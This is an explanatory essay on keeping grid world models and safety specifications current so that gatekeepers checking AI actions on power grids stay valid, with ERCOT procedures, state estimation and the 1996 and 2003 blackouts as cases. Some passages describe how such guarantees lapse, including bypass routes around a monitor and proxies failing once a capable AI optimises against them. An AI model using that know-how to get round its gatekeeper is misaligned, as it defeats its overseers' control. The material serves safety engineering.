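# Maintaining infrastructure world models and safety specifications as the systems change

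## What a gatekeeper's guarantee assumes about the system

A gatekeeper, in AI safety research, is a system that stands between an AI and the equipment the AI controls. It lets an action through only if the action meets a safety specification, a formal statement of which states or outcomes are acceptable and with what probability. Researchers have proposed gatekeepers mainly for settings where mistakes have serious consequences, such as power grids, telecommunications networks and transport. To check an action before it happens, the gatekeeper needs a world model, a mathematical description of the infrastructure and its surroundings that it can use to compute the action's effects. But infrastructure changes all the time, as crews replace cables, households install solar panels and manufacturers update the software in their equipment. A proof of safety may then describe a system that no longer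 exists, and nothing in the proof will show that it is out of date.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the general scheme, which combines a world model, a specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The paper's definition has three conditions. The specification must encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally chosen by collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee, which can range from a formal proof to a bound on the probability of failure. The world model must cover all future effects of the AI and its environment that bear on the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. This last condition is hard to meet for any system that people keep rebuilding, because those future effects include effects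 on equipment not yet installed.

### A switching action on a grid

A grid operator, the company or public body that runs an electricity network from minute to minute, must keep several quantities within limits. Voltage must stay close to its nominal value at every point. Engineers express it "per unit" (pu), where 1.0 is nominal. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), a paper on safety gates for AI in local distribution grids, uses a band of 0.95 to 1.05 pu, taken from an American standard. Frequency, 50 or 60 hertz depending on the country, is nearly the same across an interconnected grid and falls when demand exceeds generation. Each line can carry only so much power before it overheats. The grid must also survive the loss of any one element, such as a line, transformer or generator, without pushing any other element over its limit. Engineers call this the N-1 rule.

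Suppose a town draws 9 megawatts through three identical cables, each with a limit of 10 megawatts. A meter records the total but not each cable's share. An AI proposes to switch one cable out so that a crew can work on it. The gatekeeper starts from an estimate of the grid's present state, opens the switch in a copy of the world model and solves the power-flow equations. These give the voltages and line flows that result from a pattern of generation, demand and connections. The two remaining cables would carry 4.5 megawatts each, and voltages would stay within the allowed range. If one of the two then failed, the other would carry 9 megawatts, still under its limit. The action passes these checks, so the gatekeeper releases it.

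Now suppose another crew had disconnected one of the three cables a week earlier and the change never reached the model. The AI's action leaves the town on a single cable carrying 9 megawatts. The cable is within its limit, the voltage is acceptable and no alarm sounds, but a fault on that cable will black out the town. The grid has violated the N-1 part of the specification since the switch opened, even though the proof contains no mistake.

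Researchers have built similar gates for test networks. *TwinGridShield* (2026) assumes that a language model may issue any well-formed command, ignores the text that led to it, and runs the command on a read-only snapshot of the grid before the control interface receives anything. It solves a DC power flow, a linear simplification of the power-flow equations that fixes every voltage at its nominal value. The calculation is fast and yields line loadings, but it cannot test voltages. *Grid-Agent* (2025) has language-model agents propose remedies in a simulated network, where a validator looks for new violations anywhere in the network and rolls back any plan that doesn't improve matters. The paper calls these layers "essential safety guarantees", but the rollback restores the simulated network, so it protects against bad plans without addressing errors in the network model.

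### The guarantee is a conditional

The gatekeeper guarantees that if the real system behaves as some model in *M*, the set of models that the proof covers, it will stay within the specification *S*. The verifier proves that *S* holds in every member of *M*. That the real grid behaves as one of those models must be established separately.

*M* is a set because nobody knows the infrastructure exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling human behaviour by listing a class of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for each, without assigning probabilities to them. An engineer can treat the electrical resistance of a cable or tomorrow's demand the same way. A wider set is more likely to contain the real system, but it also contains more ways for an action to go wrong, so the gatekeeper will refuse more of what the AI proposes. At the far end of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale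 for world models, there is no model at all and the specification must hold in every possible world. That would be useless for a grid, since for any switching action one can imagine a network in which it causes a blackout.

Formal verification proves that a design meets a specification relative to a model, while model validation compares the model's predictions with measurements of the real system. A proof cannot validate the model, because it takes the model as a premise and uses no measurements. It can therefore be valid even if the model is wrong. *TwinGridShield* states that its guarantee covers only the variables in the model and the configured limits. The guarantee excludes unmodelled dynamics, incorrect measurements, stale topology (an outdated picture of what connects to what) and missing operating constraints, which are most of the things that go wrong with a model over time.

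*Agreement Is Not Assurance* distinguishes the true network, *M* (one network here, not a set), from the operator's copy, *M̂*, which is built from records. Such a copy is a digital twin, a model of one particular physical system that the operator updates with data from that system. The basic gate approves a request if the measurements pass a test for bad data and the highest predicted voltage stays below the upper limit by a chosen margin. But the operator uses *M̂* to estimate the present state, test for bad data, and predict the outcome. One wrong record can affect all three steps, and the results may agree with each other and still be wrong.

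One objection to this approach is that the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. The model can include its own uncertainty, and the guarantee then weakens accordingly. An AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that good enough models are possible. And every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. The last reply seems right to me, but an explicit assumption can still become false as the system changes.

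The argument from capable AI is weaker for a grid, because an AI that plans very well may still have no information about a switch that a crew left open last week.

### Four ways the guarantee lapses

The plant can change. The true network in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* consists of the topology, phase connections, line impedances, voltage regulator and capacitor settings, and the control settings of small generators such as rooftop solar. Some of these change several times a day and others once in decades. Any of them can differ from the operator's records.

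The surroundings can change while the equipment stays the same. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose test record may stop being informative once human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. They add that powerful AI will itself create new situations, so designers should assume such shifts will happen. On a grid, a gatekeeper that reliably relieves congestion in one district might encourage people to install more car chargers there, until demand exceeds the range the proof covered.

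The specification can stop describing what is safe. Suppose it allows the operator to cut off a certain feeder in an emergency, and a dialysis clinic then opens on that feeder. The gatekeeper will still approve the cutoff, which is now dangerous, even if the electrical model is fully up to date. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that measurable proxies for harm, which track it well in normal conditions, can stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against them. A specification can therefore fail because the AI has become better at planning, even if the grid has not changed.

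Finally, someone can alter the gatekeeper by installing a new solver, loosening a tolerance or adding a second route to the controls. *TwinGridShield* assumes that no command can bypass its monitor, but a maintenance engineer with a temporary login could quickly make that assumption false. Physical tampering also matters, since Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the underlying hardware.

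These lapses affect different parts of the conditional guarantee. A change in the plant or its surroundings can make the guarantee's assumptions false. The remedy is revalidation, which means repeating model validation after a change or a set interval. If the specification is outdated, the guarantee still holds but its conclusion is no longer useful, so people have to review what they asked for. If the gatekeeper has been altered, the proof is still correct, but it applies to a version that is no longer running. The remedy is re-verification, which means redoing or rechecking the proof, in part or in full.

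### How confidence runs down

Dalrymple and colleagues use a deliberately simple example to quantify how the guarantee depends on the model being right. Suppose that a proof covers *n* time steps and that, at each step, the model is wrong with probability at most *e*, given that it was right at every earlier step. Multiplying the minimum probabilities of being right at each step shows that the specification holds in the real system with probability at least (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The actual probability may be higher, because a grid that has strayed outside its model may still stay within limits through spare margin or luck.

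If a model is right in 99.9 per cent of hourly steps (*e* = 0.001), the floor after 720 hours, or 30 days, is about 0.49. For the floor to be about 0.99 after a year, or 8,760 hours, *e* must be 0.000001, which is one wrong hour in 114 years on average. To show such a rate with 95 per cent confidence from a single network's record, an operator would need about three million hours without an error, or more than three centuries.

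The formula also doesn't show that errors in infrastructure models tend to last. If the record of a cable is wrong at nine o'clock, it is usually still wrong at ten. Separating the probability *p* that the model is wrong on the first day from the probability *h* that it becomes wrong in any later hour gives a floor of (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.05 and *h* = 0.000001, the floor is about 0.94 after a year, and about 0.05 of the 0.06 shortfall was there at the start. Shortening the period of authorisation improves only the second factor. Dalrymple and colleagues propose letting a system run for a limited time and then stopping it, or moving it to a safe mode, unless it passes verification again. If the second verification uses the same outdated model, it will produce the same result as the first.

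Comparing the model with reality can reduce *p* only if the comparison could have exposed the error. Let *d* be the probability that a test reveals an existing error, and assume that a correct model always passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model is wrong falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*) after it passes. In the 30-day case above, the bound allows at most a 0.51 chance that the model is wrong. Starting from that value, passing a test with *d* = 0.9 reduces the chance to about 0.1. With *d* = 0 it stays at 0.51, however many times the operator repeats the test. This can easily happen on a grid. A month of voltage readings from calm weather may match the model closely but give almost no information about how a solar plant will respond to a short circuit, because no short circuit occurred.

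### Where the idea stands

The best-known attempt to build gatekeepers comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research. Its founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), first appeared in February 2024. It proposed that AI systems help write the world model and specification, search for proofs, and train a controller that is easy to verify, while a small, formally verified program checks the proofs. Teams of people would audit the models, because the models serve as the "root of trust" for everything else. The suggested early demonstrations included balancing electricity grids and, further down the list, keeping network models up to date, for example when new rooftop solar is installed. Dalrymple thus saw model upkeep both as something the programme might automate and as something its guarantees would depend on.

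ARIA (2024) offered £5.4m to about ten teams in a first round of applications and planned a second round of £8.4m. The University of Oxford justified one grid project, *SAGEflex*, on the grounds that operators had not adopted learning-based control of small devices at the edge of the grid because it lacked safety guarantees. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* also identifies safety, more than capability, as the main obstacle, and puts the British grid's balancing costs at over £3bn a year.

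ARIA then stopped its £18m machine-learning strand. In the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from November of that year, Dalrymple explained that this was because he now expected many of the capabilities the strand was meant to develop to arrive without it. ARIA later dropped the second round for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment, but let the first-round projects finish.

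The second version of the thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* of May 2026, reports that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely". It moves the £18m into tools for modelling and proof, and makes cybersecurity the first field of application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22m between them. The programme still aims to reach energy, among other fields, as the tools mature, but it is due to end in late 2027.

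None of this undermines the gatekeeper's logic, and maintaining the models would matter more if proofs became easier to produce. As proof search scales up, Ammann writes, trust concentrates in the specifications and the surrounding assumptions. She adds that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe it applies to the system in front of them. Grid engineers have faced a version of that problem for decades, with models they needed to run the network long before anyone proposed AI control.

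## How operators keep a grid model current

The grid model in a control room combines data that change at very different speeds. Equipment data describe the substations, lines and transformers, how they connect, and their impedances and ratings. Engineers revise these data when equipment is built, replaced or removed. Live data (switch positions and meter readings) arrive every few seconds. A gatekeeper checking a switching action needs both, because it can't calculate how much power each line carries without a record of which lines exist.

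### From the field to the control-room model

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the grid across most of the state, publishes its procedure for updating its model, including individual dates (ERCOT, 2026). It relies on transmission companies and power plant owners to report changes to their equipment. Its protocols allow information into the control-room model only through a formal change request. Each request contains instructions in a standard data format and lists any earlier requests it depends on.

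Updating a grid model begins inside the company that owns the equipment. For example, TNMP's *Real time monitoring data specification* describes the utility's system for tracking model change requests. The process starts with a notice of an anticipated model change and continues with an internal request form.

Suppose a transmission company plans to bring a new transformer into service on 10 April. It must file its request before 1 January. The owner of a new power plant would file a month earlier, which leaves time to resolve gaps in the data. ERCOT's *Network Operations Modeling Expectations for TSPs, REs, and QSEs* (2020), a guide to the process, describes four levels of validation:

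- Software checks the request on submission and refuses it if it breaks a rule.
- A model coordinator inspects the data for completeness and coherence.
- A tester checks the network layout and confirms that a power-flow calculation can run on it.
- The tester loads the change into the control-room software along with others due on the same date, simulates the loss of individual elements, and checks that nothing else in the model has broken.

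ERCOT must have a complete test model by 15 February. Transmission companies and market participants then test it until 15 March. After that, ERCOT runs the model in a copy of the control-room system that receives live measurements. Comparison software lists every difference from the previous version, including missing devices and altered parameters.

Most of these checks test whether the request is consistent with itself or with the rest of the model. Only the trial on live measurements compares the model with the physical grid, and it takes place before the new transformer carries power. If the transformer's real impedance differs from the paperwork, measurements can't reveal this until after it goes live.

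The finished model then replaces the one in use. ERCOT's *Production Load Schedule* lists 43 such replacements for 2026, most a week apart, including one on 1 April. The transformer therefore appears in the model nine days before it carries power. To keep calculations from treating it as live, its owner enters a planned outage for those nine days. ERCOT recommends adding equipment to the model about two weeks before it is due to carry power, so that a crew that finishes early can connect it without waiting for another model.

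Removal runs in the opposite order. The crew disconnects the old equipment first, and an outage record shows it as out of service until the company deletes it from the model. The order matters because each model contains the equipment due to be in service at the end of its week. If a company gave 6 April as the deletion date for a breaker, the breaker would be missing from the model loaded on 1 April while still live.

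A week before the transformer is due to go live, ERCOT staff look for it in the running model and tell the owner about any problem. On the day, the company's control room phones ERCOT's shift supervisor for permission to connect it, which ERCOT may give only if the model represents the equipment satisfactorily. This is probably the procedure's most useful rule for a gatekeeper because the physical change has to wait for the model, but it works only for changes that somebody asks permission to make.

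Some changes are reported late or discovered only after they have happened. ERCOT normally refuses late requests for new lines or transformers, except for reliability risks and emergencies. It will consider deleting equipment that no longer exists up to 20 days before a model goes live. Corrections to ratings and impedances can go straight into the running model after ERCOT has checked them with the relevant company's control room.

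When an error makes the model differ from the physical grid, ERCOT may correct the model outside the schedule but must report the change to the state's utility commission and the independent market monitor. Those reports could give a rough lower bound on how often the model is wrong, since they omit errors that nobody has found and corrections to impedances and fixed line ratings that go straight into the running model.

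### Switch positions and measurements

Once equipment is in the model, live data must show which parts are in use. ERCOT requires companies to refresh their measurements at least every ten seconds and to attach a quality code to each value. Line limits can change too, because a cool line can carry more power than a hot one. Companies may send temperature-adjusted ratings every ten minutes, and ERCOT applies them in the next operating hour.

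The switch positions in a grid model are not always reliable. Companies do not have to put remote sensors on every switch, as long as the positions they report are current and unambiguous. Staff may enter changes by hand, and they can skip any that they expect to reverse within a minute. If the signal from a switch fails, ERCOT uses the last known position, updated from outage records and phone calls. If a crew leaves a switch open, and it has no sensor and nobody enters the change, the open switch could go unnoticed.

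ERCOT also has software that alerts an operator when the reported status of equipment has differed from its modelled state for more than two hours. A two-hour delay is short for a person maintaining a database, but a gatekeeper could approve many actions in that time.

### How the state estimator works

Even when every switch position is right, the readings never agree exactly. Meters are noisy, some fail, and many points on the grid have none. A state estimator is software that computes the most likely present state of the grid from redundant measurements. The state, *x*, consists of the size and phase angle of the voltage at every point. The phase angle is the timing of the voltage wave relative to a reference point. Given these voltages, the network equations determine the power flow on every line.

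For any candidate state, the model predicts what each meter should read. Call the actual reading of meter *i* *zᵢ*, the predicted reading *hᵢ(x)*, and the typical size of that meter's error, its standard deviation, *σᵢ*. The estimator looks for the state that minimises

*J(x)* = Σ ((*zᵢ* − *hᵢ(x)*) / *σᵢ*)²

Dividing by *σᵢ* gives an accurate meter more weight than a poor one. The equations are nonlinear, so the software starts from a guess, solves a linear approximation, and repeats from the improved answer. It has converged when another round barely changes the answer. Sometimes it never converges, and the operator then has no estimate for that moment.

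Operators can also use the smallest *J* to test for bad data. If the model is right and the meter errors are independent and normally distributed, this value follows a chi-squared distribution (exactly in a linear model, approximately otherwise). Its degrees of freedom equal the number of readings minus the number of unknowns. A value far above the usual range means something is wrong with the readings or the model.

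Suppose three meters on one line, each with *σ* = 2 MW, read 100, 101 and 110 MW. The only unknown is the flow, and the best estimate is the average, 103.7 MW. The three deviations are about −3.7, −2.7 and 6.3 MW. Their squares add up to 60.7, and dividing by *σ*² = 4 gives *J* ≈ 15.2. Three readings and one unknown leave two degrees of freedom, so the data fail the test because *J* exceeds the 95 per cent threshold of 5.99.

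To identify the suspect reading, the software divides each deviation by the amount it would normally vary. For these meters that is 1.63 MW, a little less than *σ*, because each reading shifts the average towards itself. The third meter scores about 3.9, the highest of the three and above the customary cutoff of 3. Without it, the estimate is 100.5 MW and *J* falls to about 0.13, well below the threshold of 3.84 for one degree of freedom.

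The test depends on redundancy. If only two meters read 100 and 110 MW, *J* is 12.5 and the data fail again, but both readings are equally far from the estimate, so the test cannot identify which meter is wrong. With a single meter, the estimate always equals the reading, so *J* is zero however faulty the meter is. Three meters that all read 10 MW too high would also pass.

A 95 per cent threshold also rejects one good set of readings in twenty. An estimator that runs every five minutes would therefore raise about 14 false alarms a day if the errors in successive runs were independent. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but means that smaller errors are missed. The three-meter example would still fail at 99.9 per cent, where the threshold is 13.8.

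Under ERCOT's own performance targets, the estimator must converge in 98 per cent of runs each month. At one run every five minutes, the remaining 2 per cent could add up to more than 14 hours a month without a fresh estimate. For equipment at 100 kilovolts and above, the estimated and measured flows must differ by less than 10 MW or 10 per cent of the equipment's emergency rating, whichever is greater, in 99.5 per cent of samples. On a line with an emergency rating of 300 MW, a gap of 29 MW is acceptable. A gatekeeper that approved actions with only 5 MW to spare on such a line would be relying on more accuracy than the standard requires.

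### When a wrong layout looks like a bad meter

The predictions *hᵢ(x)* depend on the layout of the network. Software called a topology processor works out that layout from the reported switch positions before estimation begins. If a reported position is wrong, the estimator compares good readings with predictions for the wrong layout.

In the town from the previous section, the model has three identical cables, but only two are in service, and a single meter measures the 9 MW total. The estimator assigns 3 MW to each cable, which reproduces the total exactly, so *J* = 0 even though the model's layout is wrong.

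Now each cable has a meter too, and every meter has *σ* = 0.2 MW. The meter for the total reads 9 MW, those on the two live cables read 4.5 MW each, and the one on the disconnected cable reads zero. The model still has three identical cables, so the estimator must assign them equal flows. The best fit is again 3 MW each, but *J* is now about 338, against a threshold of 7.81.

The disconnected cable's meter deviates most, so a routine that assumes the layout is correct will discard it. *J* falls to about 92, still far too high. The meter on the total now has the highest score. Its deviation is smaller than the others, but it has so much influence on the fit that even a small deviation is suspicious. Once the software discards it too, the two remaining readings agree exactly and the test passes. The estimator then reports 4.5 MW on each of three cables, a total of 13.5 MW, although the town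 draws only 9 MW.

Every meter in this example was correct, but the software discarded the two that could have revealed the error. The correct explanation is simpler, because one wrong switch position accounts for all four readings. An estimator can find the error by recalculating with suspect switches open and then closed, and comparing the results. An engineer can also find it by noticing that two meters appeared to fail at the same place and time.

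ERCOT also uses a simpler check that needs no estimate of the whole grid. Power flowing into a junction must equal power flowing out, so its software raises an alarm when the measured flows in and out differ by more than 5 MW or 5 per cent of the largest line's normal rating, whichever is greater. If the problem keeps recurring, the company concerned has 30 days to fix it or produce a plan.

### The Midwest on 14 August 2003

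The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* describes how wrong line statuses helped disable a control-room tool on the day a blackout spread across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The tool was the state estimator at the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which was responsible for monitoring the reliability of a region that included the Ohio utility FirstEnergy. The estimator normally ran every five minutes and supplied the starting point for MISO's contingency analysis, the software that checks what would happen if another element failed.

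At about 12:15 the estimator produced a solution with an unacceptably large mismatch. A 230-kilovolt line owned by the utility Cinergy was out of service, but the model still showed it in use because nobody had yet set up the automatic link between its status and the estimator. An analyst corrected the status and had a good solution by 13:00. While looking for the problem, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator automatically every five minutes, and he forgot to turn it back on before he went to lunch.

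Staff discovered this at about 14:40 and restarted the trigger, but the estimator failed again. The Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio had touched a tree and tripped at 14:02. The line was in a neighbouring area coordinated by PJM, and its status wasn't automatically linked to MISO's estimator either. At 15:09 a MISO engineer suspected this line, but an operator mistakenly told him it was in service. He kept trying to solve the model with the line in place until about 15:29, when the operator phoned PJM and learned that it had tripped. With the status corrected, the estimator solved, and the contingency analysis succeeded at 15:41. Both tools were running automatically again by 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade of failures began.

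MISO was without these tools for almost four hours, apart from the brief manual success around 13:00. Wrong statuses caused the outage at the beginning and end of that period, and the forgotten trigger caused much of it in between. Even with the trigger on, the estimator would probably have failed from 14:02, when the second line tripped.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that the loss of Stuart–Atlanta had no significant effect on flows or voltages in FirstEnergy's area. The line mattered only because the error about it stopped MISO's estimator. FirstEnergy lost a different line at 15:05, after which its grid no longer satisfied the N-1 rule. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed shortly after 14:14 without its operators realising, and the company did not run a contingency analysis. MISO's failure therefore removed one of several possible warnings. It is unclear whether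 that warning would have prevented the blackout, since FirstEnergy would still have had to act on it.

MISO's estimator failed visibly, with a large mismatch or no solution. In the cable example, the software would have given the operator a result with no sign of error. A gatekeeper can refuse to act when it has no valid estimate, but it gets no warning when the software has hidden the error by discarding readings.

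### Operating, planning and dynamic models

Operators keep several models of the same grid, each for a different purpose. The operating model represents the equipment in service now, while a planning model represents a future grid, including lines not yet built. ERCOT maintains a planning model for each of the next six years, each representing the grid it expects at peak demand, and updates the set by 15 October each year.

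Both of these describe a grid in a steady condition. A dynamic model describes how equipment responds over milliseconds to minutes after a disturbance, such as whether a solar plant stays connected when a short circuit pulls down the voltage. The response of an inverter-based resource (a solar, wind or battery plant connected through power electronics) depends largely on software settings that the operating model leaves out.

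The operating, planning and dynamic models contain some of the same data, such as a transformer's impedance, and their values can differ. If a test shows that the recorded impedance is wrong, engineers might correct the operating model within days, while the planning model keeps the old value until October and a dynamic study uses a copy exported the year before. This can happen even when everyone follows the procedure for their own database. ERCOT requires consistent data and identical names where operating and planning models represent the same state of the grid, but it requires the yearly planning models to be consistent with the operating model only as far as practicable.

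Dynamic models are submitted separately and on a different schedule. In a presentation on its modelling deadlines, ERCOT asks for a full package 45 days before the deadline for its quarterly stability assessment. Owners of operating inverter-based plants must get approval before they change settings that affect the dynamic response. For a new plant, the final model and a verification report are due within 30 days of approval for commercial operation, so the plant may already be selling power before its final model is submitted. Periodic tests against measurements, which the next section describes, have to find any errors that remain after these submissions.

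The results of dynamic studies also enter the operating model, in a simplified form. Some of ERCOT's applications cannot represent stability or voltage limits directly, so ERCOT converts them into a cap on the total power that may flow between two areas. If a plant changes its control software and nobody repeats the study, the cap may be wrong even if every line and switch in the operating model is correct. A gatekeeper could then prove that an action stays within the cap, but the action could still make the grid unstable.

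A more ambitious gatekeeper might use the operating model to check line loadings and the dynamic model to check stability. Unless someone has reconciled the two models, its proofs may rest on different descriptions of the grid, neither of them fully accurate.

### Digital twins in grid operation

ERCOT's operating model already qualifies as a digital twin, since grid measurements update it every ten seconds or faster and ERCOT adds new equipment to it roughly once a week. ERCOT uses the state estimator's results to test for possible failures and manage congestion, so the results affect what power plants do, although the estimator sends no commands to the equipment.

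Projects called digital twins are often further from operation. In 2021 Britain's grid operator, now the National Energy System Operator (NESO), launched an industry-wide programme. NESO's *Virtual Energy System* describes it as a data-sharing infrastructure for a future network of connected twins owned by different organisations. Each twin would contribute real-time data and use data from the others. NESO's *Digitalisation Strategy & Action Plan* (2026) still lists plans to explore how a model of cascading failures could interact with this system.

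So far the programme has concentrated on moving data between organisations. NESO's *Data Sharing Infrastructure (DSI)* explains that participants exchange data directly, without storing it in the central component. A pilot, which NESO (2025) describes as a proof of concept, applied this to planned outages, with the companies that own the transmission and local networks taking part. It demonstrated secure exchange and reusable checks on data format, but NESO lists complex deployment and limited automation among its problems. Outages were a good subject for the pilot, because a neighbour's line caused the second failure of MISO's estimator in 2003. The infrastructure only supplies data to models, and does not advise operators or control equipment.

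National Grid, which owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales, uses a digital twin for long-term planning. Rogerson (2026) reports in *National Grid digital twin improves grid planning* that the tool, Triton, maps how demand is likely to grow at individual substations, which helps planners decide where to invest. A gatekeeper would need a different kind of model, because a forecast of demand in ten years doesn't show which switches are open now.

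The company has also designed a laboratory twin to help restore power after a blackout. In National Grid's *Digital twin enabled innovation for network restoration*, the twin tracks a simulated grid running on specialised hardware and supplies data for assessing the grid's condition as events unfold. This is a sensible way to test the software because engineers know the exact state of the simulated grid, which operators never know for a real one. But the test cannot reveal errors that the twin and the simulated grid share, such as a wrong impedance copied from the same record.

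## How models are tested against field measurements

On 10 August 1996 the electricity grid of western North America broke into four islands, affecting 7.49 million customers. For more than a minute beforehand, power had swung back and forth between the Pacific Northwest and California, and the swings grew until the lines between them disconnected. In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) reran the event on the region's standard dynamic model, but the simulated swings died away. A gatekeeper relying on that model could have produced a valid proof that the grid was stable.

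### What the 1996 model left out

The disturbance began at 15:42, when a 500-kilovolt line carrying 1,300 MW sagged close to a tree and tripped. Its power moved to neighbouring lines, and voltages fell along the lower Columbia River. Five minutes later two smaller lines failed, and thirteen generators at the McNary hydroelectric plant began tripping one after another because their protection malfunctioned. Oscillations started, and at 15:48:52 the lines between Oregon and California disconnected.

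The three engineers worked for the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a federal agency that runs much of the high-voltage network in the Pacific Northwest. They set up the simulated grid as it stood before the last failures and applied the recorded sequence of events. The standard model came from a database that combined each utility's data on its own equipment. It reproduced neither the growing oscillations nor the gradual fall in voltage, and after the McNary trips its frequency dipped only 60 per cent as far as the real one. To match the recordings, Kosterev and colleagues made five changes:

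- They replaced a simplified model of the Pacific DC Intertie, a direct-current line from Oregon to Los Angeles, with a detailed one. The simulated line had carried constant power, while the real line's controls had changed mode and added to the oscillations.
- They added automatic generation control, the system that adjusts power plants to restore frequency and scheduled flows. Engineers usually leave it out of such simulations. On the day it raised output on the upper Columbia, which put more strain on the lines heading south.
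- They removed the speed controls of large steam turbines from the simulation, because many real turbines take minutes to respond to a fall in frequency. The simulated frequency dip then closely matched the recording.
- They represented voltage controls on the lower Columbia as they had worked that day, including at a plant where an operator had intervened.
- They replaced simple electrical loads with a mixture that included motors, since it was a hot Saturday with heavy use of air conditioning and irrigation pumps.

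The modelers changed the loads last because, with everything else corrected, the simulated oscillations still had more damping than the real ones. Damping is the tendency of an oscillation to die away, and an oscillation with negative damping grows. Engineers could have checked most of the other changes against equipment records and operating logs, but the mix of motors in the loads was an estimate.

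In a discussion printed with the paper, John Hauer of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory commented that a regional working group had reported apparently all of these problems some years earlier, except, arguably, the one with the DC line. He blamed the loss of engineering staff and shared knowledge as utilities restructured. If he was right, most of the evidence needed to correct the model existed before the blackout, but nobody had made sure it reached the database.

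### Staged tests and playback

The most direct way to test a power plant's model is to disturb the plant on purpose. In a staged test, a crew fits recording equipment and applies a small known change, such as a step in the voltage setting. An engineer then simulates the same change in the model and compares the model's response with the recorded one. After the 1996 blackout, the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), which coordinates reliability across the western grid, required performance tests of power plants, with updates every five years.

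According to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (Silverstein, Kosterev and colleagues, 2014), such tests have several weaknesses. The owner may have to take the plant out of normal service, which costs revenue. Testing firms that use different procedures can produce materially different models of the same plant. The tests may also miss the extreme conditions that would challenge the plant in real operation.

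Playback tests a plant model against grid disturbances that happen anyway. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) at the point where the plant joins the grid records voltage, current, frequency and phase angle at high speed, with synchronised time stamps. Suppose a large generator fails several hundred kilometres away. An engineer sets the model to the real plant's output just before the failure. The software then applies the recorded voltage and frequency at the model's terminals instead of simulating the rest of the grid. The model calculates how much active and reactive power the plant should have produced. (Active power does useful work, while reactive power mainly supports voltage.) The engineer plots the calculated curves over the recorded ones to compare them.

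Playback uses the recorded voltage and frequency in place of the rest of the grid, so an error in a neighbour's model can't cause a mismatch. But a real plant's output affects the voltage at its terminals, which in turn affects its output. Playback removes this feedback by fixing the voltage in advance, so a model that would oscillate when connected to a weak grid can still match the recording.

BPA first used this kind of data to correct a plant model in 2001, at The Dalles hydroelectric plant. In 2006, WECC accepted disturbance recordings as a way to validate plant models. BPA estimated that validating the model of the 1,100 MW Columbia nuclear plant this way, without taking the plant off-line, preserved $100,000 to $700,000 in revenue.

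A mismatch can also mean that the plant is at fault. In 2009 BPA engineers noticed that generators at the Grand Coulee dam had responded to an oscillation differently from their model. They suspected that the plant's power system stabiliser, a control that damps oscillations, wasn't working, and the plant operator confirmed it. If the engineers had just adjusted the model until it fitted, they would have recorded a broken stabiliser as normal. Until the stabiliser is repaired, though, the right model for a gatekeeper is the one that includes the fault.

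### Comparing the whole grid

Even if every plant model passes playback, the grid model can still be wrong about loads, lines or controls that act across many plants. A whole-system comparison tests all of these together. Engineers reconstruct the flows just before a disturbance, apply the recorded events in order, and compare the simulation with measurements from many places. BPA did this in its study of the 1996 blackout.

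Silverstein and colleagues report that a WECC working group studies every major disturbance in this way. When Arizona lost 1,700 MW of generation on 4 July 2012, for example, the western model did not closely predict either the frequency or the extra power on a major transmission path. The match improved after engineers used PMU data to adjust the models of generator governors, which raise a plant's output when frequency falls.

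A whole-system comparison combines the effects of thousands of parameters, so errors in the model can go unnoticed. If the model overstates the governor response at one plant and understates it at another, the errors can cancel and the total will look right. They no longer cancel if a later disturbance occurs when only one of the plants is running. Playback can separate the two errors, provided that both plants have PMUs.

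### Measuring the error

An obvious measure of error is the root-mean-square difference between the simulated and recorded power:

*E* = √( (1/*N*) Σ (*P*sim − *P*rec)² )

where *N* is the number of samples. It is easy to calculate but can rank models badly. Suppose a plant's recorded output swings 10 MW either side of its average. One model predicts a swing of the right size and period but a quarter of a cycle late, which gives an *E* of 10 MW. Another predicts no swing at all, and its *E* is only about 7.1 MW. The model that misses the oscillation gets the better score.

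Kosterev and colleagues instead chose criteria related to the cause of the blackout. The simulation had to reproduce the frequency and damping of the oscillation and how both changed over time, the switch in the DC line's behaviour, the average course of voltages and flows, and the relative timing of the swings in different places. They published these figures for the voltage oscillation at Malin, near the California border:

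| Stage | Recorded | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| Start of oscillations | 0.266 Hz, damping 0% | 0.247 Hz, damping 0% |
| After automatic generation control acted | 0.242 Hz, damping −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, damping −2.62% |
| Just before break-up | 0.217 Hz, damping −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, damping −6.35% |

The simulated frequency is too low by about 7, 2 and 4 per cent at the three stages. The damping is almost exact at the middle stage and about 1.3 percentage points off at the last. If the percentages are damping ratios, as is usual, each real wave before the break-up was about 62 per cent larger than the one before it, and each simulated wave about 49 per cent larger. The real oscillation doubled in size in 6.7 seconds and the simulated one in 8.3.

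In another discussion printed with the paper, engineers at the consultancy Powertech Labs put the standard model's damping at 8.1 per cent, which would make each wave about 40 per cent smaller than the last. The revised model's error is small compared with the standard model's.

The recorded figures are uncertain too. Hauer's analysis put the final damping at −6.3 per cent, which is closer to BPA's simulation than to BPA's reading of the recording. The analysts may have used different signals or time windows. Either way, a pass mark much tighter than one percentage point would partly test the choice of analysis as well as the model.

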